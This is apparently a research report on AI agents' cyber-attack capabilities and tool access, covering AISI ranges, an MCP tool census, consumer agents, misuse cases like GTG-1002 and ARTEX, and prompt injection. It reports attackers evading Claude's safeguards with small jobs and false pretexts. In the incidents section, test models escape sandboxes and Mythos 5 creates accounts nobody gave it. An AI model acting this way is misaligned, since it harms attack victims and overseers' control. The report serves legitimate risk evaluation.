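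These scores use a different scale from the Incalmo scores. AISI counts how many attempts complete the whole attack, whereas Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if any of five attempts reached at least one asset. A model that completes an attack in 10% of attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and one that completes it in 40% of attempts would have a 92% chance.

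Other tests from the same year were less favourable to the models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark from June, found that AI systems could advance through company-like networks but were far from reliable. They overlooked ways in, lost track of long attacks after the first break-in, and set off warning signs when the network had defences. Their results also varied a lot from run to run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% for that model on the company's end-to-end attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

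### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones, like the Incalmo networks, has an intended path from start to finish. In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted path. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate domains for office work, administration and research, and the agent has to gain control of the research domain. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only the objective, and they started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login details for the domains.

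Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost finishes The Last Ones, failed every time. AISI had turned the internet off, so the models could not download missing tools or look up how a system worked. They built new tools or repaired the ones they had. They also formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

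A toolkit like Incalmo would have been of limited use here, at least in its published form, because it matches known flaws to existing exploits and Zero Energy was built to have no known attack route. The Astra models had to work out the attack themselves, and a ready-made tool cannot replace that kind of coding or research skill until someone has packaged the result.

The simulation was easier than a real company's network in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' defences against the theft of login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies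 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on them. Every run already succeeded, so better tools could not raise the score on this range, but they could make an attack faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Speed would matter to an attacker in a defended network, because a longer attack gives defenders more time to notice it.

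### Which models still need a toolkit

For the strongest closed models, a toolkit of known attacks probably adds little to the chance of success on small, undefended networks. By July 2026 the best American models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That leaves only a few steps for a toolkit to help with. This is an inference from near-maximum scores, because none of these tests ran a current model both with and without a toolkit.

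Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have much more room to improve. In the same assessment, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.5 on this range, and DeepSeek V4-Pro below Sonnet 4.5. AISI did not try special prompts, scaffolds or other improvements for these models, and says that its results probably underestimate them slightly. If the Incalmo results carry over, the underestimate may be larger for an attacker who has a good toolkit.

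It is not certain that these results carry over to open-weight models. Singer and colleagues tested both open and closed models in 2025 and got meaningful results only from the closed ones. The open models they tried with a shell, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama 3, did not follow instructions and could not run commands correctly. A toolkit evidently needs a model that can choose sensible tasks and state them in the right form, just as the desktop tools in OSWorld-MCP did little for a model that was bad at calling them. Today's open models can almost certainly do this. GLM-5.2 does about as well on a long attack as Opus 4.5, which is far stronger than Haiku 3.5, the model that emptied the simulated Equifax databases with the toolkit's help.

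Running GLM-5.2 with high-level tasks would also show why a model stalls partway through The Last Ones. AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the technical skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. If GLM-5.2 got much further when prewritten software carried out each task, technical skill was the main obstacle. If it stalled in the same place, the obstacle was more likely planning, which an attacker could not fix with better exploit software alone.

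Getting a toolkit is no longer a great obstacle for an attacker. Incalmo's code is public, and its roughly 8,000 lines of Python are well within what current coding models can write. A strong model could extend it with new procedures for a weaker one to use, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did with chemistry tools in El Agente Forjador. An attacker might want to run the weaker model on their own hardware because nobody could monitor its use or block their account, as the developer of a closed model can.

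Price is another reason to test cheaper models with good tools. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 DeepSeek runs cost about as much as one Opus run. If a toolkit raised the cheaper model's chance of completing an attack from zero to 5%, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of 71 independent attempts succeeded. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model that misunderstands a network may do so every time, and a defended network might lock out the attacker after the first few attempts. On an undefended network, even a small improvement from a toolkit could be enough for an attack to succeed.

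## Counts of the tools that agents can reach

Attack toolkits are a small part of what agents can use. To find out what else they can use, Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, counted the tools on public MCP servers from the protocol's release in November 2024 to February 2026. The count, published in March 2026, is the largest of its kind.

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, then added more from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without a star, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation, lists of links and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine tools each.

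Only about a quarter of the candidates were real servers with clearly described tools, which is a reason to be wary of unfiltered counts. Ding and colleagues note that the website mcp.so listed more than 13,000 servers by May 2025. If the same proportion of those met the criteria, there would have been about 3,400, though a directory probably contains less junk than the results of a keyword search. Stein's count is a lower bound because it leaves out the tools that companies build for internal use, and it is now ten months old.

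In January 2025 there were about 4,900 public tools. By February 2026 there were 36 times as many, a doubling about every two and a half months. Some of that growth reflects a low starting point, because the count began in the new standard's second month. The increase also doesn't mean that agents could do 36 times as much, because the total counts similar tools separately, such as those from two calendar servers by different authors.

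Stein's matching of tools to jobs gives a rough idea of how much the tools overlap. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 18,796 work tasks. Of these, 2,060 matched at least one tool, and 766 matched ten or more. Many of the unmatched tasks involve physical work. The matching is unreliable at this level of detail, but it suggests that many tools serve the same few tasks.

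### What developers publish and what people download

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, such as ticket listings. Reasoning tools analyse or plan. Action tools change something, such as a file or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. A separate label marks each server as narrow (one fixed service) or general (the whole web or a whole computer). The table compares the tools that developers published with those that people downloaded from NPM and PyPI, the main package libraries for JavaScript and Python.

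| Kind of tool | Share of published tools, % | Share of downloads, % |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6 | 31.7 |
| Reasoning | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| Action | 36.0 | 64.8 |
| Narrow | 85.7 | 54.6 |
| General | 14.3 | 45.4 |

Action tools, which can change something rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over the 16 months, although half of published tools only read data. The share of general tools in downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Stein attributes most of the shift to tools that control a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's server for the browser-automation program Playwright. General servers stayed at about a fifth of all published servers throughout, so users' preferences changed while the mix of published servers hardly did.

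Many evaluators already give a test agent a shell, and often a browser, which are the kinds of tool that people download most. But the test agent usually lacks the accounts that a real user would have signed in to.

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools, and servers for that work account for 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools and 5% of server downloads. Companies that run a service themselves, such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub, published fewer than 5% of the tools, but their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

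AI systems now help to write most new servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had worked on more than two-thirds of the AI-assisted ones. One sign, such as a settings file for a coding agent, was enough to count a server as AI-assisted, so the figure includes servers that a person designed and mostly wrote, but it misses code that someone pasted from a chatbot. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the introductory text of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those. A project's text and code can have different authors, so the two methods need not agree.

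If agents start writing tools as they need them and never publish them, a census of public tools will miss more and more of what agents can do. Stein expects the method to stop being useful at that point.

### How much the download figures can show

Download counts measure installations, so they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein found download figures for 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. A developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, while switching on a ready-made connector in the Claude app adds none because that server runs remotely. The figures therefore overrepresent programmers and the tools they are trying out.

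Stein also had to divide each server's downloads among its tools, and counted one download as one use of every tool. If a file server has four tools that read and twelve that edit, a thousand downloads count as 4,000 uses of perception tools and 12,000 uses of action tools. The action share is then 75%, even if every agent only reads files. A rise from 27% to 65% could therefore come partly from the popularity of servers with many editing or clicking tools.

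Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. Thirteen account for 79% of NPM downloads, and a separate list of thirteen accounts for 43% of PyPI downloads, so mislabeling even one popular server could change the trend.

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked the model's labels by sorting samples of 100 tools or servers themselves. They agreed with the model on 81% of the labels for perception, reasoning and action. Their agreement with one another was 0.7 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the narrow and general labels, they agreed with the model 72% of the time, and kappa was only 0.3. The model had labeled about 79% of servers narrow, so someone who always chose "narrow" would probably have agreed with it more often than the experts did.

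So the labels behind the growth in action tools are more reliable than those behind the growth in general tools. I still expect the latter growth to be real, because it depends mostly on a handful of well-known servers, and few people would dispute that Playwright gives access to the open web.

### Payments, security software and laboratories

To judge how much harm a tool could do, Stein used an O*NET survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools match medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the exception, with far more tools than its high stakes would predict. Developers have also published servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents. But tools for high-stakes occupations tend to cover the less risky parts of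 the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

The survey is a poor guide to severe harm because it rates the ordinary consequences of an occupation, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation concerns the worst that someone could do with a tool. For example, a program that finds flaws in software would get the same modest rating as the IT job it is used in.

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase is about the same as the increase in public tools in general, so payments do not seem to have become a much larger share of the supply. Stein describes the 1,578 servers in one place as able to execute payments and in another as having any payment tool, so fewer than 1,578 may be able to move money.

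Payment tools also differ in how much authority they give an agent. Some only show invoices, some create a link for a person to pay, and some pay through a company such as PayPal. One of Stein's examples, a server for the blockchain network Base, gives the most authority. It holds the private key to a wallet and can send the wallet's contents without anyone else's approval, and such a transfer is very hard to reverse.

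Security software is common enough to form its own group when Stein clusters servers by their descriptions, but the group's name doesn't distinguish attack from defence. One popular server connects agents to Ghidra, a reverse-engineering program that people use both to study malware and to look for flaws in compiled software. The attack system CAI also gives its model security tools through MCP, but it made no progress on the simulated networks described earlier. Finding such tools in a directory is therefore weak evidence that an agent could carry out an attack with them.

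Chemistry and biology tools form another group. Stein's biomedical example, BioMCP, helps an agent reason through research questions, which is far from growing organisms in a laboratory. The census has a category for tools that operate robot arms and laboratory equipment, but its examples of high-stakes servers include no laboratory equipment.

### What Muse and Dots can connect to

Most people will never install a server from GitHub, but the consumer agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2026 offer much of the same access through a settings menu.

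Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own cloud computer and browser that can fill out forms, send email and buy things. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* lists Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health among its connectors, and ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* adds smart-home devices. The user decides how much access each connector gets, so one person's Muse might only be able to read email while another's can send it.

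Muse can reach services beyond Meta's list of connectors. Because it can write software, it can set up its own connection to any service with a public API. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* reports that when its reporter asked Muse to connect to the note-taking service Notion, Muse explained the steps for setting up the link. The user still has to provide the account.

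For payments, Muse uses Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. Elsewhere, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the purchase the user has approved. This arrangement gives Muse much narrower authority than a cryptocurrency wallet's private key would, but it works in far more shops.

An agent with a browser and a working payment card hardly needs connectors to buy cloud computing or hire people, because cloud companies and freelance marketplaces sell through ordinary websites. Its main obstacles would be identity checks, sites that block bots, and a user who refuses to approve the purchase.

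How well user approval works depends on the system that requests it. By default, Muse asks before some actions but carries out those it considers low-risk without asking. A separate agent, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and Meta says Muse never sees the user's passwords or card details. But ChannelNews cites a Reuters report that Meta delayed the launch after employees found security flaws and cases in which safeguards could be bypassed. Meta says Muse has since met the company's minimum standard for release but will still make mistakes.

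OpenAI's Dots also have their own cloud computers and browsers, and their plugins connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. A Dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords that the model doesn't see, and the user can also connect a personal computer. When nobody has given it a task, a Dot does research in the user's apps but can't send messages, change anything or control the browser. An agent with the same accounts can therefore take far fewer actions when it works unprompted.

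These agents reached the public quickly. The Indian Express reports that the Muse app was downloaded an estimated 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

### How a tool gets into a marketplace

Anyone with a GitHub account can publish an MCP server there, whereas OpenAI reviews each app before listing it. OpenAI asks developers for details of the app's MCP connection and guidelines for testing it, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* also requires an app to respect the terms of any outside service it connects to. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches app submissions and rolls out store in the new year* reports that an app may ask users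 only for essential information.

These conditions apply to one app at a time. An email app and a payment app can each meet them, and a user can then connect both to one agent. An approved app can also be used in a setting its developer did not originally have in mind. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records that from March 2026 developers could distribute approved apps as plugins for Codex, the company's coding agent, where they may be available alongside a shell.

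Since May, ChatGPT has also read general instructions that an app's server sends when it connects, which it uses to work out how the app's tools fit together. The server's operator therefore gives the model guidance as well as tools. In June, OpenAI let users choose whether connected apps ask permission every time, before any change, or only before important changes. Agents with the same apps may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do unsupervised.

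The effect of removing a tool from a marketplace depends on where the tool runs. If it works only through the marketplace owner's application, the owner can cut off every user at once. If people run the tool's server on their own machines, their copies keep working after the marketplace removes it, and people can still share the code.

A listing shows that somebody offers a tool under a certain name and description, but not that the tool still works or that users have given it access to an account worth misusing. Stein recorded each server's description only once, so the census can't show how many servers have since changed or broken.

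Public listings can still give evaluators early notice of tools that popular products later add. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. An evaluator watching GitHub would have had four to eight months to include a calendar in tests. Stein chose this example in hindsight, and many public servers presumably never become part of a popular product, but checking the listings takes little effort.

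### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documentation for 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and thirteen were platforms that companies use to build agents for their own work. Twenty of the 30 supported MCP, though developers often promoted their own connectors over open servers.

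Information about safety was much harder to find than information about features. The index has eight fields on safety and evaluation for each of its 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 entries are blank. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on tests and safeguards) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing.

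A blank entry means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, so the developer may have run tests and kept the results private. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. They also left out documentation that covered only the underlying model. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety tests. So for most agents, outsiders can read about tests of the model alone but not with the agent's tools.

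The company platforms had the largest share of blank safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. Many of these platforms let agents update customer records through connectors, and some agents start work whenever an email arrives or a database changes. On HubSpot's Breeze, for example, the customer configures the agent and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model, so neither is well placed to test the whole agent alone.

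## Reports of misuse and accidents involving connected agents

Developers publish little about how they test connected agents, so outsiders learn about real harm mostly from reports that AI companies and security firms write afterwards. The incidents in these reports happened on live networks, with working accounts and sometimes with defenders, which simulated networks mostly lack. But they were not experiments, and it is often hard to tell what the tools contributed.

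### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

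Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the person supervising it spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

The attackers gave Claude Code a set of MCP servers that let it run commands on remote machines, control a browser, analyse code and test for weaknesses. These servers mostly ran open-source scanners, password crackers and similar software that professional security testers use. The attackers themselves built a framework that split each intrusion into small jobs, assigned them to separate copies of Claude and tracked the results. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and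 were testing defences.

### What Claude did and what people did

Besides running ready-made programs, Claude wrote attack code for a flaw it had found, worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The attack therefore depended on coding skill as well as the ability to follow tool descriptions. Anthropic still considers the "orchestration of commodity resources" more important, because the attackers needed so little software of their own.

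Claude gained authority over the victims' systems by finding credentials inside them, and people then approved the use of those credentials. None of the tools came with that authority.

Claude also invented findings, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The 80 to 90% figure covers work during the operation, so it apparently leaves out building the framework.

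The share of the work Claude did is also a poor measure of what it could have done alone. CyberScoop counted at least four points in the attack at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back. As an illustration, if each result Claude handed over at those points had a one-in-three chance of being false, and one false result ruined the attack, only about 20% of attacks would get past all four points without a reviewer. A reviewer who caught every false result and had Claude try again could get most attacks through with a few minutes' work at each point.

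### Experts' doubts about the report

Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made the same complaint about missing indicators and pointed to the low success rate. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes critics who went further and called the report "made up".

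Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps those organisations, but it does not let anyone else check how much of the work Claude did. MITRE has since added the campaign to its public catalogue of attacks, but the entry does not independently confirm the account, because every technique in it rests on a single reference.

Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques casts doubt on how new the campaign was, but it supports Anthropic's claim that the attackers needed little special software. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. That is harder to answer, because a network scanner works just as well for a person as for Claude, and the only public figure for how many people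 the group would have needed without Claude is Klein's estimate of ten.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and speculated that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, the campaign may be a poor guide to how such groups normally use AI.

### The Sonnet 4.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, about two weeks after it detected the campaign. According to the system card, expert red-teamers who had tried the new model thought it could not conduct mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. The attackers had evidently used an older Claude model, because Anthropic was already banning their accounts before the release. Yet in November Anthropic described their campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI had carried out largely without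 human intervention.

The findings conflict less than their wording suggests. The red-teamers judged what the model could do mostly by itself, whereas GTG-1002 had a purpose-built framework, a set of working attack tools and people who threw out false results. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. It was also not especially advanced, since most of the techniques were familiar. A model can therefore fail the red-teamers' standard and still do most of the work in a real espionage campaign.

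The system card is weaker evidence about misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a model that can succeed without help, and simple techniques are enough against a badly defended target. Better tools might have changed the result, as they might have in the system card's tests on simulated networks.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Comparing GTG-1002 with less famous attackers can show whether it was unusual. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

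The attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques an account used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let Claude chain those techniques together and act on live networks.

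This fits the results on the simulated networks, where a toolkit mattered more than the choice of model, but it is an interpretation of one prominent case. Guru and colleagues do not compare accounts with and without a scaffold. They do find that people who used only the chat interface had much the same risk scores as people who used Claude Code or the programming interface. That seems to count against the view that tools determine risk, though the interface is a rough proxy for tools, since a chat user can copy commands into other software by hand and a programmer can connect almost anything to the model.

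Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% asked for help writing malware, while 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. The accounts in that smaller group had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample could also obscure a link between skill and risk, because Anthropic can study only the people it catches, and it chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. If the most skilled attackers are also the best at avoiding detection, many of the cases that combine high skill with high risk would be missing.

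### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but later attackers could download one. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes HexStrike AI, an open-source program that uses MCP to connect models to about 150 security tools. Its developer, Mohammad Osama, said it was for defenders. The security firm Check Point said attackers had quickly begun using it, but the evidence was forum posts in which people discussed using it.

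Criminals also sell this kind of assembly. Xanthorox, a service on illicit marketplaces, was advertised as having its own model. According to Google, it relied on open-source MCP servers and on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

By September 2026 the evidence was much stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and some attackers used public frameworks such as PentAGI. None of the cyberattacks involved Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers managed to do but not what is typical.

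One PentAGI user was a French-speaking activist who worked alone against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 organisations, partly by using an exploit that Claude had helped write for a previously undocumented flaw. As with GTG-1002, the attack combined a ready-made framework with code the model wrote.

Other attackers relied mainly on stolen credentials. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft, who began most of their intrusions this way. In one intrusion, a single developer's token gave the attackers full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Some affiliates also stole their victims' keys to AI services and used those services to run further attacks, so the usage appeared under a legitimate customer's name.

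The most widely used framework is probably ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub in July 2026. An operator gives it a target and an objective, and its agents use existing security tools to look for a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports an FBI warning from November that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX works with Claude and GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. This finding somewhat supports testing inexpensive models with good tools.

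The developer took ARTEX off GitHub in October, but copies continued to circulate. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel. Some of those systems may belong to legitimate testers.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The attackers it lists are a mixed group. They include two groups that investigators link to China, one of which, Vapor Panda, specialises in espionage, as well as a South Korean gang whose members stole about 8.2 million records. The list shows that skilled groups find ARTEX useful, but it doesn't show how far a beginner could get with it.

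### Where attackers with AI failed

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker of low to medium skill, either one person or a small group. With help from at least two commercial AI services, the attacker got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within six weeks. CyberInsider reports that the security company Hunt.io found a custom MCP server in the same operation. The server passed information about a victim's network to DeepSeek and Claude, which returned step-by-step plans.

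The attacker got into many devices through weak passwords and exposed login pages, but largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward routes. AI supplied knowledge and labour, and the plans were technically accurate, but the attacker still had to handle unexpected problems. When a system differed from what a plan assumed, the attacker couldn't debug the attack or think of another approach, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

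Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found an attacker in China who used an agent to choose and attempt attacks. In May 2026 the agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, had a shell, attack instructions written for it, and an MCP server for finding exposed systems. When its first attack failed, it compared ten families of products, picked a more promising flaw, downloaded a public exploit and looked for vulnerable systems. It adapted sensibly, but none of its attacks succeeded because the systems it found lacked settings that the exploits required.

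The same attacker also carried out manual attacks, which took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. This is the closest the case reports come to comparing attacks with and without an agent, but the comparison isn't fair because the manual attacks used different flaws against different targets. Unit 42 thinks the agent would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings.

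The next table puts the reported successes beside the number of targets.

| Attacker | Targets | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A handful |
| Lone activist with a public framework | 42 | At least 14 |
| Storm-0940, with ARTEX | More than 2,250 | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | More than 200 | At least 9 |
| Attacker found by Unit 42 | More than 460 | At least 14, none by the agent |

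The success rates are not comparable, because a target may be a carefully chosen ministry or one address in a mass scan. Storm-0940's targets were customers' Microsoft 365 environments, which the group tried to reach through a supplier. Most of the attacks failed, but at this scale a low success rate can still produce many victims. Storm-0940 had 162 victims with a success rate of 7%.

### Why the cases can't measure what tools add

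Estimating how much a framework adds requires a comparison with similar attackers who lacked it, and no case report includes such a group. For example, about 80% of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude Code, an agent with a shell. If investigators found that eight of the ten worst attackers had used such an agent, that would not show that it helped them, because one would expect the same proportion even if the agent made no difference.

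Each AI company can also monitor only the use of its own models. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002's use of Claude but not what the group did with other software, and it can't see an ARTEX user who runs DeepSeek. Anthropic reasonably suggests that other leading models probably show the same patterns, but its own data can't confirm this.

Amazon and Unit 42 could see attackers working with several models because the attackers had left their files open to the internet. Check Point likewise read the databases of ten misconfigured copies of ARTEX. These cases give the fullest view of how attackers use AI, but they all involve people who made basic security mistakes. More careful attackers may get better results from the same tools.

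### Agents that follow planted instructions

In all these cases, the person running the agent intended the harm. An agent can also harm its owner if an attacker plants instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow them using the owner's permissions, so the attacker needs no access of their own.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system. The system then disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to several AI providers. The criminal tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days, but never reached the unreleased Claude model they were seeking. MCP-SafetyBench tests models against attacks of this general kind, using real MCP servers. Such a test measures how easily an outsider can turn an agent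 against its owner, but the damage also depends on what the agent is authorized to do.

### Mistakes and unintended access

Agents can also cause harm by mistake, without a malicious owner or planted instructions. Unit 42 learned about the attacker's operation through such a mistake. On a command from its owner, the agent started a file server in the owner's home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed the owner's keys, target lists and attack logs to the internet. A company's agent with only a shell and a network connection could expose customer records in the same way.

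Evaluators have also misjudged what their own agents could reach. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

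One of those models, Mythos 5, tried to publish a software package on a public registry but had no account there. It found an email provider that would let it sign up, created a mailbox and used the new address to open a registry account. Nobody had given it an account on either service, so a list of the tools and credentials supplied for the test would not have included either account.

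## What developers test and what rules ask for

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". How far such a rating applies to a deployed agent depends on which tools and access the testers supplied.

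### The tools in GPT-6 Astra's tests

OpenAI tests for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement means speeding up AI research, and it is the closest of the three to autonomy. The table shows what OpenAI says it gave the model in some of the main tests.

| Test | Tools and materials | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: four sets of laboratory questions | None described | Not stated |
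| Biology: protein prediction | Python in a container | Web search |
| Biology: mutation forecasting | Python, sequence-analysis software, biological AI models | Not stated |
| Cyber: ExploitBench | Source code, debugging tools | Not stated |
| Cyber: ExploitGym | Source code, build materials | None |
| Cyber: attacks on a real browser and operating system | Codex, debuggers, disassemblers, up to 64 subagents | Web access |
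| Cyber: Irregular's outside tests | Not listed | None |
| Self-improvement: training a small model from scratch | One GPU, training code | Not stated |
| Self-improvement: improving an existing model | One GPU, stored datasets | Yes |

OpenAI does not mention third-party connectors when describing any of these tests. Most of the test environments resemble a programmer's workstation, with a shell or similar tool and the files needed for one job.

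The setup for the browser and operating system attacks comes closest to what a well-equipped attacker would have. Experts watched the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

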